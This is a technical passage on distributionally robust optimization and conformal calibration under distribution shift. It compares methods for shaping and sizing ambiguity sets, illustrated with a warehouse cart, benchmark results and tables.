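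A designer who knows on physical grounds that no push exceeds 0.15 metres can exclude the 5-metre pushes more directly, by restricting the set to distributions on that range. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes of such a set. At radius zero, it contains only the distribution of the logged pushes. Once the radius reaches the width of the range, 0.15 metres for the cart, it contains every distribution on the range and gives the same answer as the hard bound. The designer can use the hard bound to prove that the cart never hits the shelves, and the ball adds information about how often large pushes occur.

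### Letting only named mechanisms change

The balls described so far measure the size of a change without regard to its cause. A hospital may change how often its doctors order a blood test while its patients stay the same. To describe such a change, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, split the distribution of the data into three factors,

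P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(V | W, Z),

and allow only the middle one to change. Z contains what stays fixed, such as the patients' ages and histories. W is what may change, here the decision to order a test, and V is everything else, such as the test result. The method searches for the subgroup of a chosen size on which a model performs worst, and requires Z to have the same distribution in the subgroup as in the full data. When Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a real diagnostic model against unrestricted changes in its inputs, the worst case had a very different mix of ages. When they allowed only the test orders to change, the ages stayed the same.

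The designer still has to choose the size of the subgroup. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that nobody can easily tell which size is plausible. In one of their examples, the worst 20% subgroup corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They prefer to limit the change in the mechanism itself:

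P(test | age, disease) = σ(η(age, disease) + δ), with |δ| no larger than a chosen limit.

Here η is the current log-odds that a doctor orders the test, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. If a hospital currently tests 80% of its sick patients, a limit of 1 on δ allows testing rates between 60% and 92%. A doctor can judge whether that range is realistic.

Both methods only reweight existing data, so, like the KL ball, they exclude events that never occur in that data. Thams and colleagues prove that every distribution in their sets has the same support as the training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. For the cart, such a set could include distributions with a larger share of trips on a wet floor, but none with a push above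 0.12 metres.

A causal model can instead limit a Wasserstein ball, which leaves room for unseen values. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) starts from equations that give each variable as a function of its causes plus an independent noise term. It keeps the equations fixed and lets only the noise change. Earlier methods preserved the order of the variables in time, or the list of which variables affect which. Ehyaei and colleagues argue that the resulting sets are still unrealistic, because a cause with almost no influence can become a strong one.

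The cart's equation has the required form, with the push as the noise. An ordinary Wasserstein ball around logged pairs of successive errors includes distributions in which the steering removes only a tenth of the error. The causal version keeps the factor at 0.8 and changes only the pushes, so the set is smaller at the same radius and the resulting design is less cautious. But if the cart is carrying a heavy load and its factor is really 0.9, the causal set excludes the true distribution, while the ordinary ball may still contain it. The method also assumes that no hidden cause affects several variables at once. The equations may be estimates, and Ehyaei and colleagues show that the result approaches the correct one as data accumulate, provided the equations have the right form.

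### Which shifts occur in practice

Many structured sets rely on a distinction between two kinds of shift. In an X-shift, or covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. In a Y|X-shift, that relation changes. If the cart spends more time on wet floors and the log records wetness, that is an X-shift. If its wheels wear down and nobody records their condition, the same recorded floor and load produce larger pushes, which is a Y|X-shift.

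Cai, Jiang and Li (2024) argue in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* that designers have to assume some such structure, because old data would be useless if the new distribution could differ from the old one in any way. If only the distribution of inputs has changed, the designer can collect new inputs without their outcomes, estimate how much more or less common each kind has become, and reweight the old data to match. Reweighting avoided overly cautious decisions in the paper's experiments, but the main guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are exact.

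The assumption that only the inputs change often fails in tables of census and traffic records. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 169 pairs of settings in which a model trained in one place or year lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when tested in another. It used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares a model's errors in the two settings on inputs that are common in both. A difference there points to a Y|X-shift, a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, and the method attributes the rest of the drop to the inputs. Y|X-shifts accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of the pairs, though the first paper's introduction puts the share at 80%.

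| Prediction | Trained on → tested on | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
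| Income of at least $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last case by changing the mix of ages, because they found so few natural examples dominated by X-shifts. For data like these, a set that fixes the relation between input and outcome leaves out the main source of error. Images may be different. People usually label an image by looking at it, so the input contains most of what determines the label.

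Sets that allow the relation to change have not done much better in tests. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks from areas such as medicine, finance and education. They chose only tasks on which well-tuned ordinary models lose accuracy when the setting changes. The loss ranged from 1.25 percentage points, for predicting incomes in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer their next question correctly. The methods included DRO over a chi-squared ball, over all subgroups above a minimum size, and over a list of named groups. No method consistently beat the ordinary models. Robust methods could narrow the gap between familiar and new settings, but they lost accuracy in the familiar ones.

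Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations and found DRO competitive in three of seven settings and weaker in the rest. The results varied greatly with the configuration, and tuning the methods on data from the new setting improved them markedly. The researchers suggest that DRO is sensitive because its ambiguity sets contain no information about where the model will be used.

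Gardner and colleagues found a strong linear trend between accuracy in a familiar setting and accuracy in a new one, with a correlation of 0.81. Liu and colleagues found that this relation nearly vanished in some cases, such as the move from California to Oregon. The apparent disagreement may come largely from what each study compared. The trend in TableShift, the study by Gardner and colleagues, pools 15 tasks, and a task that is hard in one place tends to be hard elsewhere. Liu and colleagues compared models on one task at a time, which is closer to the choice a designer faces.

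Neither study establishes whether ambiguity sets are useful for safety guarantees. Both measured predictive accuracy, not whether the true distribution lay inside the set. Their DRO methods used reweighted data or named groups rather than Wasserstein balls. They ran DRO on neural networks, while some of the strongest ordinary models were ensembles of decision trees, so model type may explain part of the difference. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, tree ensembles did well in six of the seven settings, but their accuracy did not hold up noticeably better when the setting changed. They suggest that the trees may simply have fitted the original data better.

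Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs and trained over 100,000 models. Several shifts at once usually hurt performance more than one. Models that performed better under one shift tended to perform better under others, whereas in the tabular results the rankings changed from shift to shift. Simple data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, gave the best overall results. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines augmentation with DRO. Its method searches near each training example for an altered version with a high loss, within limits that reflect the shifts expected for the task, and then trains on both the original and altered examples. Unlike reweighting, this method can add values that the data never contained.

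Adding a missing input to the data sometimes helps more than changing the ambiguity set. Liu and colleagues studied the income model trained in California and found that the relation between income and the recorded inputs differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in occupations such as business and education. They suspected that language was a cause, since most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so they added English proficiency from the census. This reduced the drop in accuracy in Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent change in the relation was a change in an input missing from the dataset. Adding English proficiency made no significant difference when they moved the model from California to South Dakota.

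## How large to make an ambiguity set

So far the cart's Wasserstein ball has had a radius of 0.005 metres, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. The radius behind a guarantee needs a better justification. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for setting it, which differ mainly in what they require of the set. Some require it to contain the true distribution, while others require only that it lead to a good decision.

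### Covering the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence, 1 − β. They start from a concentration bound, which limits the probability that a log of N independent readings lies far from the distribution that produced it. If each reading consists of d numbers (with d other than 2, which needs a slightly different formula), then for any r up to 1

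P(W₁(P, P_N) ≥ r) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N r^max(d, 2)).

Here P is the true distribution, P_N is the log with equal weights, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for r gives the radius

r = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/max(d, 2)).

The true distribution is then inside the ball with probability at least 1 − β. When it is, the worst expected loss over the ball is at least as large as the true expected loss. This holds for every decision and every loss function at once, so the same ball can be reused for all of them.

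The rule assumes that all readings are independent and come from the same light-tailed distribution, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast. The two constants depend on how light the tails are, so someone has to quantify how rare extremes are before using the formula. For the cart, a physical limit on the pushes is enough to do this. If every push lies between 0 and 0.15 metres, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a usable radius of 0.15 × √(ln(2/β)/(2N)). For 200 readings and 95% confidence, that is 0.0144 metres, nearly three times the illustrative 0.005.

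The exponent makes the radius shrink slowly when each observation contains many numbers. The cart's log has one number per reading, so the radius shrinks with the square root of N, and halving it takes four times the data. In ten dimensions the radius shrinks with the tenth root, so halving it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the data, and quartering it takes over a million times. This happens because readings must lie close to wherever the true distribution has probability, and filling ten-dimensional space takes many points. If 200 points are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the typical gap between them is about 200^(−1/10), or 0.59. The same problem can arise with the cart. If large pushes tend to follow one another, a designer may want to treat ten successive pushes as one observation, and the log then holds only 20 observations of ten numbers each.

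Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using this radius in practice. The constants from the proof make the ball larger than necessary. The bound on the loss may also hold when the ball misses the true distribution, and the formula does not use the readings' values. Too large a radius can make the data irrelevant. In their portfolio problem, the best robust choice approaches an equal split among all the assets as the radius grows, whatever the recorded returns.

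Simulation can remove some of the excess. In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) assume that the true distribution belongs to a chosen class. They draw many distributions from the class, generate many artificial logs from each, and measure how far each log lies from the distribution that produced it. For each distribution they find the radius that covers the required share of its logs, and they use the largest of these radii. Suppose the cart's designer assumes that pushes are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum somewhere from 0.12 to 0.15 metres. For 200 readings and 95% confidence, this method gives a radius of about 0.006 metres, less than half the 0.0144 from the general inequality. The reduction comes entirely from the assumed class, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies if the pushes are not evenly spread.

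Papagoudis and Boskos also give each region its own radius. Their example places two fire stations in a long, narrow city, using logs of 100 incidents. At 70% confidence, a single ball needs a radius of 0.319, while three regions get radii of 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. These add up to more than 0.319, but the worst case can no longer apply the whole allowance to incidents from one region, so the resulting decisions can be better. The test was favourable because the true distribution was in the middle of the class used to set the radii. A confidence level of 70% is also low for safety applications.

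### Covering only the best decision

Better proofs cannot remove the dimension problem. As Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, point out, the distance between a log and its source itself shrinks no faster than N^(−1/d). They therefore ask less of the set. Let x* be the decision that is best under the true distribution. Their ball need only contain some distribution, not necessarily the true one, under which x* is best. The smallest radius that achieves this is

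R(x*) = min {W(Q, P_N) : x* is the best decision under Q}.

Although x* is unknown, Blanchet and colleagues work out the distribution of R(x*) across logs when N is large, and they set the radius at, say, its 95th percentile.

Their simplest example is estimating an average. If the decision is an estimate of the cart's average push, x* is the true average. The smallest change that gives the log this average is to shift every reading by the same amount, so R(x*) is the difference between the true average and the log's. If the pushes have a standard deviation of 0.03 metres, the 95% radius is 1.96 × 0.03/√200, or 0.0042 metres. With ten numbers per reading, the error in the average still shrinks as 1/√N, so halving the radius takes four times the data instead of 1,024 times.

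The method also gives a statistical meaning to the penalty that many regression methods place on large coefficients. Engineers usually choose the weight of this penalty by trial and error. Blanchet and colleagues prove that several of these regression methods are equivalent to DRO over a Wasserstein-type ball whose radius determines the weight. By their formula, going from 10 inputs to 1,000 at 95% confidence raises the weight by less than half. In their experiments, the calculated weight did about as well as one chosen by trial and error.

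In high dimensions, a ball this small will usually miss the true distribution, which is a serious drawback for safety. Blanchet and colleagues prove that the loss computed by solving the robust problem is probably within C/√N of the best achievable loss, for some constant C. But it may be above or below that loss, so it does not provide the upper bound on the true loss that a safety case needs. The result also holds only in the limit of many readings, which must again be independent and come from one distribution.

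Rui Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) repairs part of this. A result that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also use helps to explain how. If a loss has Lipschitz constant κ, its worst expected value over a ball of radius r is at most

(average loss in the log) + κr,

and for convex losses on an unlimited range it is exactly that. The ball therefore acts as a surcharge on the average. The sampling error in an average is of order 1/√N in any dimension, so a surcharge of the same order can exceed it even when the ball misses the true distribution. Gao turned this idea into upper bounds, with small remainder terms, that hold for a finite log and for all the decisions under comparison at once. In return, the bounds need conditions on the tails of the distribution, on the smoothness of the losses and on the variety of the decisions.

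The smoothness condition fails for a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 when the cart touches the shelves, because such a loss has no finite κ. The designer can replace it with a ramp that rises from 0 at 0.9 metres to 1 at 1 metre. The bound then applies, but it counts near misses as partial collisions. Because the radius now depends on the loss, operators who later use the same log to bound a different loss need to recalculate it.

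### Choosing the radius by results

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap instead of a formula. To cross-validate, the designer might split the 200 readings into five groups of 40, find the robust decision for each candidate radius from four groups, and measure its loss on the fifth. The designer repeats this with each group as the test and picks the radius with the lowest average loss. The bootstrap draws new logs of 200 readings from the original log, with replacement, and tests on the readings left out of each draw. Neither procedure needs constants or assumptions about tails. However, *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) warns that people often use cross-validation in ways that can lead to the wrong decision.

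Jun-ya Gotoh, Michael Jong Kim and Andrew Lim (2021) found in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that a small radius greatly reduces the variance of the reward on new data, while its effect on the mean is almost an order of magnitude smaller. The mean changes little because it is nearly flat around its peak. Suppose a decision x has an average reward of 2x − x² and a variance proportional to x². The average is highest at x = 1. If a small radius moves the decision to x = 0.9, the average falls by 1%, to 0.99, and the variance falls by 19%.

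Gotoh and colleagues proved this for smooth, concave rewards and φ-divergences. They suggest using the bootstrap to plot mean against variance for a range of radii and choosing a point on the curve. In their examples, setting the radius by a standard confidence level such as 90% could lead to very cautious decisions, whereas choosing the radius with the highest estimated mean often gave too little protection.

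Testing on held-out data works only if the test readings can reveal a bad decision. No logged push exceeds 0.12 metres, so any steering share above 0.12 keeps the cart off the shelves in every test, and cross-validation cannot distinguish a share of 0.13 from the current 0.2. If pushes of 0.15 metres are possible, a share of 0.13 lets the error grow to 0.15/0.13, or 1.15 metres, while a share of 0.2 holds it to 0.75 metres. Tuning is reasonable for average losses, where every reading carries some information, but the log contains no data for tuning against a collision that has never happened.

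### Models that the data could not rule out

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent approached the problem from another direction. In *Robustness* (2008), they consider people who have a model of the economy but suspect that it is slightly wrong. Such people should take an alternative seriously if the available data could hardly distinguish it from their own model. Hansen and Sargent measure this with a detection error probability. Imagine a statistician who sees N readings and picks whichever of the two models makes them more likely. The detection error probability is

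½ × P(picks the alternative when the nominal model is true) + ½ × P(picks the nominal model when the alternative is true).

The detection error probability is the chance that a statistical test picks the wrong one of two models. It is 50% for identical models and falls towards zero as they become easier to tell apart. The designer chooses a threshold, often 10% or 20%, and sets the radius of the ambiguity set so that the detection error probability between the nominal model and the worst-case model stays at or above that threshold.

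Suppose the cart's log also recorded the direction of each push, and the nominal model is a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. The alternative has the same spread but a steady drift of m metres per step to one side, perhaps because the floor slopes slightly. The statistician picks the alternative if the average push exceeds m/2, so each kind of mistake has probability

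Φ(−√N m / (2 × 0.05)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 200 readings, this equals 10% when m is 0.009 metres. The set should therefore allow for a drift of 9 millimetres per step, which would hold the cart an average of 5 × 0.009 = 0.045 metres from the line. With only 50 readings the allowance doubles to 18 millimetres, and with 20,000 it falls to 0.9.

People with no intuition for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance that Hansen and Sargent use, can still understand a threshold of 10%. A drift of 9 millimetres corresponds to a divergence of 0.016. But the rule excludes some changes that look possible. The earlier change in the mix of aisles, with twice as many crossings of the rough one, has a divergence of 0.044. A statistician with 200 readings would confuse the two mixes only about 2% of the time, so a 10% threshold excludes the new mix. This is good evidence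 that the cart was not already using the rough aisle that often when the operators made the log, but it is not evidence about next month's delivery routes.

### Radii that adapt to the situation

The rules so far give one radius per log. In several 2026 papers, the radius varies with the circumstances, and sometimes the centre or shape of the set does too.

In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Guo (2026) sets the radius with a model that predicts the distance between the nominal distribution and the true one from features of the task, such as the number of readings and how much they vary. Guo then uses conformal prediction to correct the model's predictions. For each of T further tasks, Guo subtracts the predicted distance from the true one, then sorts these errors and adds the kth smallest to every new prediction, where k is (T + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. The ball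 with the corrected radius contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β if the T tasks and the new one are exchangeable.

Computing those errors requires knowing the true distribution behind each calibration task. That is possible in simulation, but a warehouse with one floor and one log has no such tasks. The correction also requires at least 19 calibration tasks at 95% confidence. When Guo applied the method to real portfolios with 12 calibration periods, k was 13, more than the number of periods, so the formula returned an infinite radius.

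In the largest experiment, a shop must order stock before it knows demand. Guo compared four methods on 25,000 simulated tasks with a target of 95%. Regret is the extra expected cost compared with the best possible order.

| Centre and radius | True distribution inside the ball | Average radius | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Learned centre, predicted radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
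| Learned centre, predicted and corrected radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Learned centre, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The ball that most often missed the true distribution led to the best orders. The three learned versions have the same regret because, in this problem, the radius adds the same amount to the cost of every order and so never changes which order is best. Their higher regret comes from the learned centre, which predicted demand less usefully than the plain log. Coverage with the corrected radius also varied around its average, from 84.4% to 98.3% across 25 combinations of demand pattern and log size.

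In a second experiment, with simulated portfolios, the correction raised coverage from 80.9% to 95.3% and did not detectably change regret. These coverage figures rely on an approximate distance, which was off by about 25% on average in the few cases where Guo could check it against an exact calculation.

A radius can also change from day to day. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a neural network to widen the ball when forecasts of share prices look unreliable. Part of the training penalizes the radius by 0.9 for each unit below the forecast error and by 0.1 for each unit above it, so the radius with the lowest average penalty is the 90th percentile of the error. Other parts reward small radii and good investment results.

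Over 515 days of trading in 20 American shares, the radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius around the same forecasts. The annualised return was slightly lower, at 26.3% instead of 27.5%, and losses on the worst days were about the same. But the next day's error fell within the radius on only 75.5% of days, short of the penalty's 90% target. Guo explains that the training traded coverage for performance and a smaller radius. An investor may accept that trade, but a safety guarantee would depend on reaching the 90%. When training omitted the lopsided penalty, the radius collapsed, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money.

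Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, correct the shape of the set before choosing its size. If a forecast is right, a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. If 30% of the cart's pushes land in the top tenth, the forecast understates large pushes. Zhou and colleagues estimate such discrepancies from data that the forecasting model has not seen, and then stretch every distribution in the ball to match. Their radius, which applies before the stretching, is

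r = D × (ρ + √(ln(4/α)/(2M))).

D is the length of the range of outcomes, ρ bounds the error in the estimated correction, and M is the number of scenarios simulated from the forecast. For the cart, with a range of 0.15 metres, 10,000 scenarios and α = 0.05, the second term adds 0.002 metres, and simulating more scenarios can make it as small as needed. The first term is harder to estimate. Zhou and colleagues use a bootstrap with an allowance for smoothing, which approximates the bound in their theorem.

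Their argument for the correction is that more data cannot fix a model of the wrong form. Suppose the cart's designer fits a bell curve to the pushes, and the best possible bell curve lies 0.01 metres from the true distribution. Refitting with more data can never bring the fitted curve closer to the truth than that, so a ball around it can never safely have a radius below 0.01. A flexible correction removes this limit. In simulations with four kinds of faulty forecast, retraining eventually caught up with the correction when the fault was a simple shift, but not when the model could not represent the changed spread or the rare extremes.

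Zhou and colleagues also planned for power cuts, using records from an Indianapolis electricity company. They fitted a forecast of outage lengths to data from 2014 to 2016, then made monthly decisions from 2017 on, each time resetting the size of the ball using the previous 12 months of data. Over most of the period, the corrected sets gave lower and steadier regret than either a fixed forecast or a retrained one, including for the longest outages. Their theorem covers only independent data from a single distribution, so it does not explain why the method worked as conditions drifted over the years. The theorem also requires a bounded range of outcomes, and the study caps outages at 48 hours, so a week-long outage counts as two days.

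### Sampling error and future conditions

There is a general objection to calibrating a radius from past data, and it applies to nearly everything above. It runs as follows.

1. The log comes from the distribution P that held while the operators collected it.
2. The rules measure how far the nominal model may lie from P, or how much that gap could harm a decision.
3. When the nominal model is the log itself, this distance shrinks towards zero as readings accumulate, and a well-calibrated radius shrinks with it.
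4. The system will run under another distribution, Q, and more readings from P do not shorten the distance between the two.

So if Q differs from P at all, a long enough log produces a ball that leaves Q out. Suppose a wet floor adds 0.01 metres to every push, so that Q lies exactly 0.01 metres from P. With 200 dry-floor readings and a radius of 0.0144 metres, the ball usually happens to include Q. With 2,000 readings the radius falls to 0.0046 metres and the ball almost certainly excludes Q, so the guarantee covers less of what may happen even though the operators have ten times as much data.

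Defenders of DRO correctly reply that the designer can make the ball larger than sampling error requires. If Q lies within s of P, and a ball of radius r contains P with some confidence, then by the triangle inequality enlarging the radius to r + s makes the ball contain Q with the same confidence. Guo proves that when every loss has Lipschitz constant L, this enlargement raises the worst-case loss by at most Ls. For the cart's average error L is 5, so covering the wet floor adds 0.05 metres to the bound. But the designer still has to choose s, which, like the hard bound W, is a number about the world that the calibration did not supply.

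Past shifts can also provide evidence for s. If the operators have logs from many months, they can measure how far each month moved from the one before and allow for a shift of that size. This is the reasoning behind resetting the radius every month, as in the Indianapolis study. However, it requires many past shifts, not just many readings. With 12 past shifts, the next one has a 1 in 13 chance (about 8%) of exceeding them all, and this figure holds only if the next shift is exchangeable with the past ones.

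Guo's first paper includes two tests of how calibrated radii behave when conditions change. One used 1,000 simulated tasks in each of four conditions and compared a centre based on the plain log with one that a neural network predicted from the circumstances. Both had a radius calibrated for 95%, and Guo tried the second with an added safety margin. The percentages again depend on the approximate distance.

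| Condition | Log as centre | Predicted centre | Predicted centre with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the calibration tasks | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Inputs lower than any seen before | 95.5% | 91.0% | 97.6% |
| Inputs higher than any seen before | 95.5% | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Forecasting model deliberately wrong | 68.9% | 19.4% | 33.2% |

The margin was large enough for unfamiliar inputs but far too small for a faulty model, and no one could have told from its size beforehand whether it would be enough. The more sophisticated centre also did worse than the plain log in every condition, because it relied on a relation that had changed in the new conditions or had never been learned.

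In the other test, conditions changed abruptly and then gradually over 1,500 steps. A fixed radius covered the truth at 59.3% of the steps and never recovered from the abrupt change. A radius that widened after each miss covered it at 94.9%, close to the target, and one that gave recent data more weight reached 94.7%. This is the best evidence for the defenders, since the adaptive radius coped with a shift that nobody had specified beforehand. However, it missed the truth before it adapted, and the faster of the two adaptive methods took 123 observations to recover, while the other took 292.

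How much those observations matter depends on the consequences of an error. An electricity company that misjudges a few months of outages can make up the loss later. A cart that meets a steady push of 0.25 metres reaches the shelves in eight steps, but the radius needs 123 steps to catch up. Because the cart's operators know that floors get wet, they can hose the floor down, log another 200 pushes and measure s directly. They can't run such an experiment for a change that nobody has thought of.

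## Conformal calibration, and what distribution shift does to it

Most formulas for the radius of an ambiguity set require some knowledge of the distribution, such as how fast its tails fall, but conformal prediction does not. It ranks a model's past errors and uses one of the larger ones as a bound on the next error. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Fit the model on part of the data and set the rest aside for calibration.
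2. Give each of the K calibration readings a score, usually the size of the model's error.
3. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest, where k is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up and δ is the miss rate the designer tolerates.
4. Use that score as the bound on the next error.

The cart's model predicts that an error e(k) will become 0.8 e(k), so the model's prediction error is the push w, and the scores are the logged values of |w|. Suppose the operators found the factor 0.8 on earlier trips, so all 200 readings can be used for calibration. With δ = 0.05, k is 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, rounded up to 191, and the bound is the 191st smallest score.

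The method assumes that past and future readings are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The next push is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so it lands in one of the first 191 with probability 191/201, just over 95%. The argument holds for any distribution and any model, though a bad model gives wide bounds. Independent readings from one distribution are exchangeable, but pushes from a floor are not if large ones tend to follow one another.

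Setting data aside leaves less for calibration. If the operators needed half the log to estimate the factor, only 100 readings would remain. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) avoids setting data aside. Its procedure gives a design algorithm the data points that the current design handles worst, and stops when the design satisfies the requirement on all the others. The fewer points the algorithm needed, the stronger the guarantee.

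### Coverage for the log actually collected

The 95% above is an average over all the logs the operators might have collected. The bound from the one log they have may cover more or less than 95% of future pushes. If the readings are independent, a bound set at the 191st smallest of 200 readings covers less than 95% of future pushes in about 45% of possible logs.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare methods by a stricter standard. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the log, the bound must cover at least a share 1 − δ of future readings. The condition is easy to derive when the bound is the largest reading. Let q be the size that a share 1 − δ of all pushes stay below. The largest reading covers too little only if it is smaller than q, which requires all K readings to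 be smaller than q. Each is smaller with probability 1 − δ, and they are independent, so the requirement is

(1 − δ)ᴷ ≤ β.

For 200 readings and β = 0.05, 1 − δ can be as high as 0.05^(1/200), or 0.985. The cart's largest reading, 0.12 metres, therefore bounds about 98.5% of future pushes with 95% confidence. If bounding 95% of pushes is enough, the designer can use the 196th smallest reading with the same confidence. That is five places above the reading that bounds 95% of pushes only on average.

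Solving the condition for K gives the smallest log that yields any finite bound. Long and colleagues compare this exact calculation with two cruder ones that use the general inequalities of Bernstein and Hoeffding. All figures are for 95% confidence.

| Share of future readings covered | Exact | Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 343 | 639 |
| 99% | 299 | 1,712 | 15,178 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 17,119 | 1,499,866 |

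With fewer readings, the method returns an infinite bound, so the cart's 200 readings are too few for a 99% claim, whatever their values.

Control engineers derived the same formula through scenario optimization. They choose the best design that satisfies one constraint for each recorded sample, then bound the probability that a new sample violates it. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) show in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* that ranking scores is a scenario problem with a single variable. For the cart, the solution is the smallest W that is at least as large as every logged push, which is 0.12. Discarding the four largest readings and solving again gives the 196th smallest. In the problems they analyse, if the design has d variables and the engineer discards r of m samples, the average probability of violation is at most (r + d)/(m + 1). For W alone, with nothing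 discarded, this is 1/201. Scenario optimization can also certify designs with several variables, usually if the constraints are convex.

### A thousand steps

A bound that covers 98.5% of pushes still allows 1.5% to exceed it, or about 15 in a run of 1,000 steps. If 1.5% did exceed it, the chance of a run with no larger push would be about 1 in 3 million. Averaged over possible logs, that chance is one in six, because the largest of the 200 logged pushes and the next 1,000 is equally likely to be any of the 1,200.

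A push above 0.12 metres need not cause a collision. Even when the cart is 0.6 metres from the line, at the edge of the band for W = 0.12, it reaches the shelves in one step only if the push is at least 0.52 metres. But the calibration limits only how often pushes exceed 0.12 metres, not how large they can be.

The designer can instead calibrate on whole runs. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) do this in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* for a car that has to avoid a pedestrian, with the largest prediction error over a trajectory as the score. For the cart, the score could be the largest distance from the line during a 1,000-step run. If 299 independent runs all stay below 1 metre, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of future runs will too. Only the runs have to be independent, so pushes within a run may depend on one another, but the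 calibration takes 299,000 steps of driving.

### Raising the level or adding a margin

Conformal prediction and DRO can both provide this stricter guarantee. Long and colleagues show that both start from the 1 − δ quantile of the logged scores and increase it to allow for sampling error. Conformal prediction raises the quantile level, which selects a larger logged score. DRO keeps the level at 1 − δ and adds a margin r to the quantile, where r is the radius of a type-∞ Wasserstein ball.

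The conformal correction depends only on K, δ and β. The margin that Long and colleagues certify for DRO is

r = (1/m) √(ln(2/β)/(2K)),

where m is a lower bound on the probability density of the scores over their whole range. If the cart's pushes were spread evenly between 0 and 0.15 metres, r would be 0.0144 metres. If pushes near the top of that range were a tenth as common as this, r would be 0.144 metres, almost the entire range. The formula therefore requires knowing how common the rarest pushes are, which a log of 200 can hardly reveal. In practice people tune r until the results look right. The bound then still covers every distribution within r of the log, but nothing guarantees that the true one is among them.

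DRO has an advantage in small samples, where it gives a finite bound and conformal prediction gives none. It can also be tighter when large scores are rare and far apart, because conformal prediction uses a logged score as its bound, and the next one up may be much larger. In simulations with 1,000 readings, the Hoeffding version of conformal prediction overshot the true 90% value by 4% to 22%, and DRO by 3% to 10%. However, Long and colleagues chose the DRO margins by checking them against distributions they knew.

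They then tested the methods on three tasks, with 1,000 calibration readings and a target of 90% coverage in at least 90% of trials. An image classifier and a language model answering multiple-choice exam questions each returned a set of possible answers. For both, the score was 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. In the driving task, a simple rule predicted a vehicle's position six seconds ahead, assuming constant speed and heading, and the score was the error in that position. Each cell gives the share of 1,000 trials that reached 90% coverage, then the average set size.

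| Method | Images (1,000 labels) | Exam questions (4 options) | Driving (radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 54.7%, 1.8 labels | 55.7%, 1.76 options | 55.4%, 24.0 m |
| Conformal, exact correction | 90.4%, 2.0 labels | 89.1%, 1.84 options | 89.0%, 24.8 m |
| DRO, smaller margin | 90.6%, 2.3 labels | 88.7%, 1.93 options | 92.9%, 24.9 m |
| DRO, larger margin | 96.5%, 3.0 labels | 95.5%, 2.07 options | 100%, 26.9 m |

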